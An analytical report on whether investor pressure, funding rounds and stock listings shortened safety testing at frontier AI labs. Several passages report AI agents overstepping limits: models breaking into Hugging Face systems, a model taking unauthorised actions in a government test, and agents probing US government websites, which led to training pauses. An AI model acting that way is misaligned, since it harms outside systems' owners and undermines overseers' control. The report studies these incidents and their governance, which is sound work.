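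Investors have increasingly accepted such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies that listed this way since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures help explain why investors seldom refuse to buy, though they don't prove that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

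Founders who hold a majority of votes can still respond to a falling share price. In late October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to cut Meta's staff costs by 20% and spend less on data centres and virtual reality. Soon afterwards, Meta forecast heavy spending on both, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Two weeks later Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, and Meta later reduced its investment plans. Advertising sales were weak at the time, so he might have made cuts anyway, but the changes were close to what Altimeter had asked for.

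The cost of AI may also make these founders depend more on investors. Google already plans to raise money for its build-out, and according to an October 2026 KSL headline, Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion. Investors would gain little voting power by buying new shares, but they could refuse to buy them.

### Decisions that investors have changed

Investors' influence over labs is clearest in decisions about leadership and money. Microsoft's job offer helped Altman return to OpenAI. Conditions in two funding rounds pushed OpenAI to remove its profit cap by a fixed date, and Microsoft obtained a very large cloud contract in return for its consent. Investors probably also influenced Meta's spending cuts, though the evidence is weaker.

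No public record shows an investor making a frontier lab delay a particular model, test it for longer or cancel it for safety reasons, or ordering a lab to release a model that its managers thought unsafe. The explicit power to stop a release at OpenAI came from a state attorney general, and SoftBank's conditions concerned the company's structure.

Investors may have had few chances to intervene. A shareholder usually learns about a model when customers do, and the right to elect one director gives little control over the chief executive's decisions. Influence over who runs a lab may matter more. An investor who helps a fast-moving chief executive keep the job affects every later release, even without discussing any of them.

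Among investors, Microsoft came closest to a direct role in the safety of a single model. In late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users, including some in India, before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. When The New York Times asked about this in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it, adding that the board had approved the tests afterwards. Microsoft could skip the review because it had access to the model and a product to improve with it, which a venture fund with the same stake would not have had.

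## Whether funding pressure has shortened safety testing

Funding pressure could shorten safety tests even if investors never mention them, because managers may hurry to have a new model to show before they ask for money. Journalists and former employees have described several rushed tests, most at OpenAI, but they rarely name investors as the cause.

### Reports of shortened tests in 2024 and 2025

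The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the first major model to go through the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed these evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

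OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of its preparedness team conceded that the timing was tight but thought a week was enough. The team had rehearsed the tests beforehand, and if the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version it had already tested. But the team had to warn the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

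Other tests of GPT-4o took longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the model's safety report, describes more than 100 outside testers who worked from early March to late June, from about ten weeks before the launch to six weeks after it.

The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, so OpenAI may have hurried to get ahead of a rival. OpenAI's next large funding round closed almost five months later.

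In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the report and links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, though some dangers may appear only when a skilled person spends weeks looking for them. GPT-4 was also a bigger advance on its predecessor than most 2025 models were, so it may have needed more testing.

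OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) add in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that other companies had published such reports months late or not at all.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The public evidence for 2026 is mostly about delays. News reports give the dates of these delays but not how many days labs spent testing each model, so they don't show whether routine testing has become longer or shorter since 2025.

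During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and it added more monitoring. Monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, and OpenAI reported that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

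OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The delay was short, and OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. On that date, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was considering a pause coordinated with rival labs.

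Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised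 behaviour, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 23 October, about four weeks after the pause began, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

Both labs were reportedly preparing to go public during the summer pauses, and Anthropic delayed training again in November, the month of its listing. The prospect of an enormous share sale evidently didn't stop them from pausing. It may have encouraged them to, since a company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from another break-in.

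But none of these reports says that investors asked for a pause. Some people in the industry credited an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Nolan thought the labs were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. The summer and September pauses all followed incidents. Both labs kept selling their existing models, so they gave up research time but little immediate revenue.

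### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A written promise to test or pause can protect safety staff from pressure, because managers who want to hurry have to break the promise openly or rewrite it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten such promises to account for what their competitors do.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. The same update ended pre-release tests of whether a model could manipulate people. One outside researcher found that reasonable because manipulation is hard to measure before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing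 models adapted with further training.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic then changed parts of the policy:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments of a model that it was still improving from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly.
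- In May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that would apply to that model. The standard no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model.
- On 24 February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other labs did.

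Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the last change: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, US politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful labs paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. This last argument assumes, as Anthropic's mission does, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

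An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It did not mention investors, though a company about to sell shares to the public would have had little reason to blame them. It had announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days earlier. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

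Anthropic also described how the pace of development undermines testing. It supported a laboratory trial of whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A lab could therefore test each model for as long as before and still know less about the model it is selling.

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

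This resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. It also means that investors can release Anthropic from the promise by funding a rival until the rival catches up, even if they ask nothing of Anthropic.

Safety rules have also become stricter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023, and to apply safeguards earlier in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

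### Launches and funding rounds

If labs hurry to impress investors, launches should cluster shortly before funding rounds. The table lists some major launches alongside a funding round or share sale at the same lab.

| Launch | Funding round or share sale | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 23 January 2023 | Funding, by 7 weeks |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's $6.6 billion round, 2 October 2024 | Launch, by 20 weeks |
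| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | The same round | Launch, by 3 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's $3.5 billion round, 3 March 2025 | Launch, by 1 week |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | OpenAI employees' $6.6 billion share sale, early October 2025 | Launch, by 8 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's $30 billion round, 12 February 2026 | Launch, by 1 week |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic's stock-market listing, 19 November 2026 | Same month |

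Most of these launches came before the funding, two of Anthropic's by only a week. But labs now release models so often that some launches will inevitably fall shortly before a funding round by chance. A lab that launches six models a year at regular intervals will have launched one within the previous four weeks about 46% of the time. Labs also negotiate a round for weeks before they announce it, so investors may have settled on a price before the launch, although they may have tried the model privately during the talks.

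The dates alone don't show how long anyone tested. The known testing times fit poorly with the claim that funding pressure shortened testing. Microsoft made what was then the largest investment in OpenAI during the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. The one-week evaluation of GPT-4o took place long before the next round closed. The 2025 report fits better, because it appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, and some of the hurried tests may have overlapped with the negotiations.

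A contract that paid a lab for launching a product would be stronger evidence that funding pressure shortened safety testing than a launch date close to a funding round. SoftBank had such a contract with Cruise, a self-driving car company, but the known funding conditions at OpenAI and Anthropic concern corporate structure and revenue.

### What staff and the companies blame

Employees see how a lab tests its models, but few see its negotiations with investors. Their testimony is therefore better evidence that a lab rushed its testing than of why it did.

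Jan Leike, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after leading a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, another researcher who left that year, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date".

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening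 its safety practices. Robinson's account is valuable because he worked on so many launches, but the habit he describes could exist at a lab with any kind of funding.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would because a lab under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

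Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gave up money to leave. However, he had worked there for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently announced steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Neither side gave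 investors as the main reason for the dismissals. If Korbak is right, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell outside testers, which could weaken tests without shortening them.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, days after the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. Business Today (2026) wrote that a push to "ship fast" to satisfy investors and compete with OpenAI may have compromised his team's work, but it attributed this claim to unnamed "industry observers", not to Sharma.

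*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites five people, three of them former employees, who said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Some people now doubt that this culture can survive a stock-market listing. Anthropic responded that it wants to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

Politicians also cite competition with China as a reason to hurry. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

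Rivals and launch dates thus come up far more often than investors, which suggests that any pressure from investors reaches safety staff mostly indirectly, through a deadline or a competitor's new model. Investors may still bear some responsibility, because they supply the money that makes rivals a competitive threat. An Anthropic manager who fears losing customers to OpenAI may also be thinking of what the loss would do to Anthropic's valuation.

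### Google DeepMind, a lab without funding rounds

Google DeepMind, which gets its funding from its parent company, also releases models quickly. On 18 November 2026, it launched Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

Google has also been late with safety information. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and defended the delay by calling the early version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the following month. The two labs behaved similarly that spring despite very different funding.

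Google's four releases in seven weeks don't prove that it tested any of the models too little. Related models can share many tests, and a large company can test several at once. Google at first offered one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users. Restricting access limits the harm that an undiscovered flaw can do. Google may have done it for that reason, or because it was short of chips or wanted to keep rivals from copying the model.

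Capital markets affect Google too. Investors trade its parent's shares every day, its managers own some of those shares, and it plans to raise money for its AI build-out. It also has to respond to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could not have become such strong competitors without investors' money.

The comparison is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that labs hurry because they are about to raise money. Competition for customers better explains why all three labs move fast. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists a race for market share among the forces that distort safety decisions in frontier AI, and that race affects Google whether or not it needs outside funding. Semafor reported that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no lab can slow down alone without help from regulators. Fundraising could still make OpenAI and Anthropic hurry more, but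 finding out how much would require comparable testing times from all three labs.

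## Private ownership, stock-market listings and time horizons

Google DeepMind gets its money from a parent company that can decide how long to wait for a return. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, who want their money back on different schedules. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI put off its own listing that year and gave safety as the reason.

### How long each kind of investor can wait

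A safety test may prevent an accident that would otherwise happen after an investor has sold their stake. That investor gains from the test only if the buyer pays more for a carefully run lab.

| Investor | How long it can hold | What could make it impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Usually about ten years, sometimes with short extensions | Its managers must raise their next fund well before this one ends |
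| Sovereign wealth fund | Decades | A government that needs the money |
| Employee of a private lab | Until the lab arranges a share sale or lists | Having most of their wealth in one company |
| Strategic investor | No fixed limit | Its own quarterly results, and its wish to sell more chips or computing power |
| Lender | Until the loan falls due | Doubts about repayment |
| Fund that picks its own shares | No fixed limit | Clients who compare its returns every quarter |
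| Index fund | As long as the share stays in the index | Clients who withdraw money |

Venture funds may be less patient than their ten-year contracts suggest, because a successful listing helps their managers raise the next fund. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry*, studied 433 US companies that went public with venture backing. At the time of listing, young venture firms had sat on the companies' boards for 14 months less than established firms had. Gompers concluded that young firms hurried companies to market to build a reputation. Sequoia and the other long-established backers of frontier labs have less need to build one.

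Employees of a private lab can usually sell their shares only on dates the lab chooses, which gives them a reason to want good news just before a sale. Once the company lists, they can spread their sales over several years, so a single launch matters less to them.

A lender needs the lab to survive only until the loan falls due. Index funds have a much longer time horizon. They don't sell when a lab misses a forecast, so they put little short-term pressure on managers, but they also can't refuse to buy shares in a lab they consider reckless.

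### The listings of 2026

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January and raised roughly $560 million and $620 million respectively. Their combined total was a little over 1% of what Anthropic's offering raised ten months later. Investors were willing to buy Zhipu's shares even though it had lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of about 190 million.

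A Chinese lab may face less short-term pressure from stock-market investors than from private ones. Venture contracts in China commonly let investors demand repayment if a company has not listed by an agreed date. Companies listed in Hong Kong need to publish accounts only twice a year, while US-listed companies normally report every quarter.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on 12 June at $135 a share, valuing it at about $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total after its banks sold extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, so a slow quarter at xAI need not affect the share price much. This gives xAI some of the protection from market pressure that Google DeepMind has inside Alphabet.

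Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft prospectus on 1 June. Anthropic (2026) described this as gaining "the option to go public", not as a decision to do so. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, had fallen 13% since early October. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but they still ordered almost seven times the shares on offer.

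The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion including the additional shares the banks bought. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the larger total, and selling shareholders got the rest. With the $26 billion from chip and cloud companies, Anthropic took in about $117.6 billion before fees.

### Why OpenAI stayed private

In June, OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public. On 11 September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and Fortune published its interview with him the next day. He said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week, two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

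Altman's argument was partly about control. He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He also wanted to work out how the industry and governments could cooperate, and was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

But OpenAI had been leaning towards delaying its listing since June, before the Hugging Face break-in. 金融界's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, attributes this mainly to SpaceX's falling share price and advisers' doubts about demand from small investors. The advisers told Altman that OpenAI could wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower one. He reportedly refused to consider the lower valuation.

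SpaceX shares peaked above $225 but had fallen to $108 by the close on 31 July, 20% below their offering price, according to 金融界's *AI独角兽IPO盛宴按下暂停键* (2026). The same article cites a brokerage that valued OpenAI at $700 billion to $800 billion, below its valuation in March's private funding round.

OpenAI's losses may have mattered even more than the market. Anthropic listed during a fall in technology shares, but it had an adjusted operating profit, whereas OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Zhipu's listing shows that a loss-making company can still sell shares, though OpenAI would have needed far more money from investors. Slow growth is a less likely explanation. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue had risen 20% between June and July.

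By November private investors were buying into OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, well above Altman's reported minimum. This weakens the argument that he was only waiting for a better price. But OpenAI had not filled that round, and a few private buyers can negotiate protections that the public doesn't get. The price and the losses are enough to explain the decision in June, though the summer's incidents may have given Altman another reason by September. His explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI stayed private through a strong market because its safety work was unfinished.

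Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026 while preparing for a stock-market listing, so a lab did not have to stay private to be careful. Private ownership also did not free OpenAI from competition. According to NPR, Altman was still describing a "race dynamic in the fog of war" among the labs in November, and he considered it bad.

### How a listing could shorten a lab's horizon

Investors reprice a listed lab continuously while the market is open, but a private lab only every few months. Managers also take analysts' forecasts seriously. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 US finance executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's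 value. A lab could cut safety testing for the same reason, although the survey recorded only what executives said they would do.

Whether quarterly reporting causes the problem is less clear. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found that US companies invested considerably less after they began to report more often between 1950 and 1970. But Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found no clear effect on investment when Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007, or when it stopped requiring them in 2014.

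Anthropic's third quarter, its last before it filed publicly, is a small test of whether a coming listing makes a lab chase profit. The company made a loss, after what Rijo reports was an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Renting 12% less compute at short notice would have avoided the loss, provided revenue held up. Anthropic evidently didn't think prospective shareholders would insist on a profit. They may have wanted growth instead, which would encourage a lab to buy more chips and release models sooner.

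The staff's shares are another source of pressure. Insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes the rest of the timetable:

- Current and former staff and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price.
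- Investors and staff can sell roughly another 1.3 billion in four steps between 15 December and 2 February.
- A further 1.7 billion become available two trading days after the annual results, with more following each later earnings report.

Many insiders will therefore be able to sell just after the company reports its results. In Stein's model, managers neglect the future more when they expect to sell more stock at today's price. In the earlier example with a weak response to current profits (α of 0.1), the hurdle for unseen investments rises from 34% to 65% if managers expect to sell a fifth of their shares instead of a tenth.

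Anthropic's co-founders, who control most votes, are under much less pressure of this kind. They sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, or about 1.4% of their combined holding, which would put the hurdle at only 13%. Their plan to give away 80% of their equity could raise the hurdle, since charities need cash and would probably sell. Inquisitr reports that Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could make more good causes depend on the share price.

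The 5,300 employees hold an average of about $44 million each, though the distribution must be very uneven. Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy scholar at Cornell University, told NPR that this wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". It could also make staff more independent. A researcher who has sold enough shares to live on risks less by objecting to a release, or resigning over it, than one who cannot sell.

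### How a listing could lengthen it

The best argument for a longer horizon is the money raised, because a lab that does not need another funding round has less reason to time a launch for investors. The proceeds of the share sales and Anthropic's September reserves total almost $250 billion, enough to pay the lab's compute commitments until about the spring of 2029 if it earned nothing and had no other costs. OpenAI, by contrast, went back to investors within months of its $122 billion round.

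Dario Amodei made this argument on the day of the listing. NPR quotes him as saying that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The cash won't remove the need for investors indefinitely, though. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has already promised to buy, and the company may want to sell shares again to pay for that compute.

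A listing also lets impatient investors leave without making demands on the company. When a venture fund reaches the end of its life, it can sell its shares to a pension fund that will keep them for decades. In a private lab, the same fund might press managers to arrange a sale or prepare for an IPO. This advantage depends on who buys the shares, since a hedge fund that plans to sell next month can just as easily replace a patient owner.

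### What happened to other companies that went public

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones 3.7%. Private companies also increased investment several times as much when their investment opportunities improved. This difference in response was largest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news and disappeared where they hardly react, as Stein's theory would predict.

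Private and listed companies may differ in ways the comparison missed. Asker and colleagues therefore also followed companies that went public to let existing owners sell shares, not to raise money for investment. These companies became less responsive to new opportunities after listing. However, most private companies in the data were far smaller than a frontier lab and didn't need capital markets to pay for their projects.

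In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies that withdrew might already have been in trouble, so he used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to isolate the effect of going public. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research. Going public reduced the quality of a company's patents, measured by citations from later patents, by roughly 40% over the next five years, but didn't reduce their number.

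Many of the best inventors left after the listing, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies partly offset this by hiring new people and buying other firms' inventions. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. Anthropic's founders have similar protection, since they control most votes and the company names Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, as chair.

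Research on industries that need a lot of outside money reaches a different conclusion. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied 74,670 natural-gas projects in the United States. When expensive new opportunities appeared, private companies sold the projects to listed companies, which could raise the capital, rather than drilling more themselves. Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, found that listed companies produced more and better patents than private ones in industries that depend on outside finance, but not in industries that can fund their own investment. Frontier AI depends on outside finance more than almost any other industry, so these two studies are probably the better guide to how a listing affects a lab's investment.

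Economists usually treat higher investment as good, but in an AI race it could bring dangerous models sooner. If Anthropic behaved like the listed companies in Asker's study, it would spend less on its next model, and shareholders' impatience would slow the race. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester similarly forecast that a listed Anthropic would make its programming tool, Claude Code, cheaper to run before making it more capable. But a lab saving money can also cut safety research, so the danger falls only if the cuts to capability research matter more.

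### Anthropic's pledge and its critics

Before he rang the opening bell, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He had written in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and had promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic. Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's prospectus asked buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". Mowshowitz thought the filing nevertheless played down how much the company would give up for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's new shareholders may have expected fewer sacrifices than Amodei's speech implied.

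On 18 November, the day before trading began, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement.

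The signatories disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI progress. The economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, also signed. So did a co-founder of xAI and one of Hugging Face, whose companies compete with Anthropic or have published models that do.

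On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

Most of these complaints concern what Anthropic did as a private company, so they are poor evidence about the effect of the listing. The accusation about branding is more relevant. If investors pay for a reputation for safety, Anthropic has a reason to protect it, and a visible accident would be expensive. But if investors can't tell a careful lab from one that only sounds careful, they will pay for the reputation whether or not the lab has earned it.

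### Safe Superintelligence, a lab without a product

If private investors can be patient, those backing Safe Superintelligence should be. Ilya Sutskever founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Their founding statement promised that its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

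Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. The following April they put in about $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion. The valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months although the company had no product or revenue, so a lab evidently doesn't need frequent launches to attract private money. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever's record as a researcher probably mattered a great deal, and few other founders could have raised so much on those terms.

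The $3 billion is small by frontier standards and would pay for roughly one leading model's final training run. Sutskever has argued that the gap in compute for research is narrower than it looks, because larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers. If his company needed hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, its investors might still ask for revenue. They had also waited less than a year when they made the second investment, which is limited evidence of their patience because their funds can wait ten years.

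The plan faced threats besides investors. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, Gross left to join Meta. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might release AI earlier than he had intended, both because the research could take longer than expected and because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand and prepare for it.

Investors who are patient about revenue are not necessarily cautious about AI. The backers of Safe Superintelligence don't need a launch this year, but they valued the company at $32 billion, and it would be worth little if a rival built superintelligence first. Their patience removes the pressure to release unfinished work but leaves the large prize for winning, which drives competition in most formal models of the race. The company also has no customers to complain about an unreliable model and no products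 for outsiders to test.

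## Disclosure, liability, insurance and shareholder votes

A private company such as Safe Superintelligence can keep almost all its work secret. A lab that lists its shares in the United States has to publish its accounts and main risks, and investors can sue it for leaving out something important. Before Anthropic's listing, WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), an article on a law journal's website, pointed out that frontier labs had grown almost entirely on private money, without these duties.

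### What securities law makes a lab reveal

A US prospectus must describe the material risks of buying the shares, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Once listed, a company updates these risks in its annual and quarterly reports. It must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. This rule concerns harm to the company's own systems, so a lab whose model broke into somebody else's network might not have to report it as quickly. No rule specifically requires a lab to reveal that a model failed a safety test.

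Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstated a material fact or left out one it should have included. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend on how far the share price has fallen below what they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. The company can reduce the damages by showing that something other than the misstatement or omission caused the fall.

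These claims could be very large. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the main part of its offering, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If the price fell to $60 because investors learned that Anthropic had left a dangerous failure out of its prospectus, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total.

Investors who sue over statements made outside a public offering usually have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. The ban on such deception also covers private share sales, so OpenAI cannot lawfully lie to its investors.

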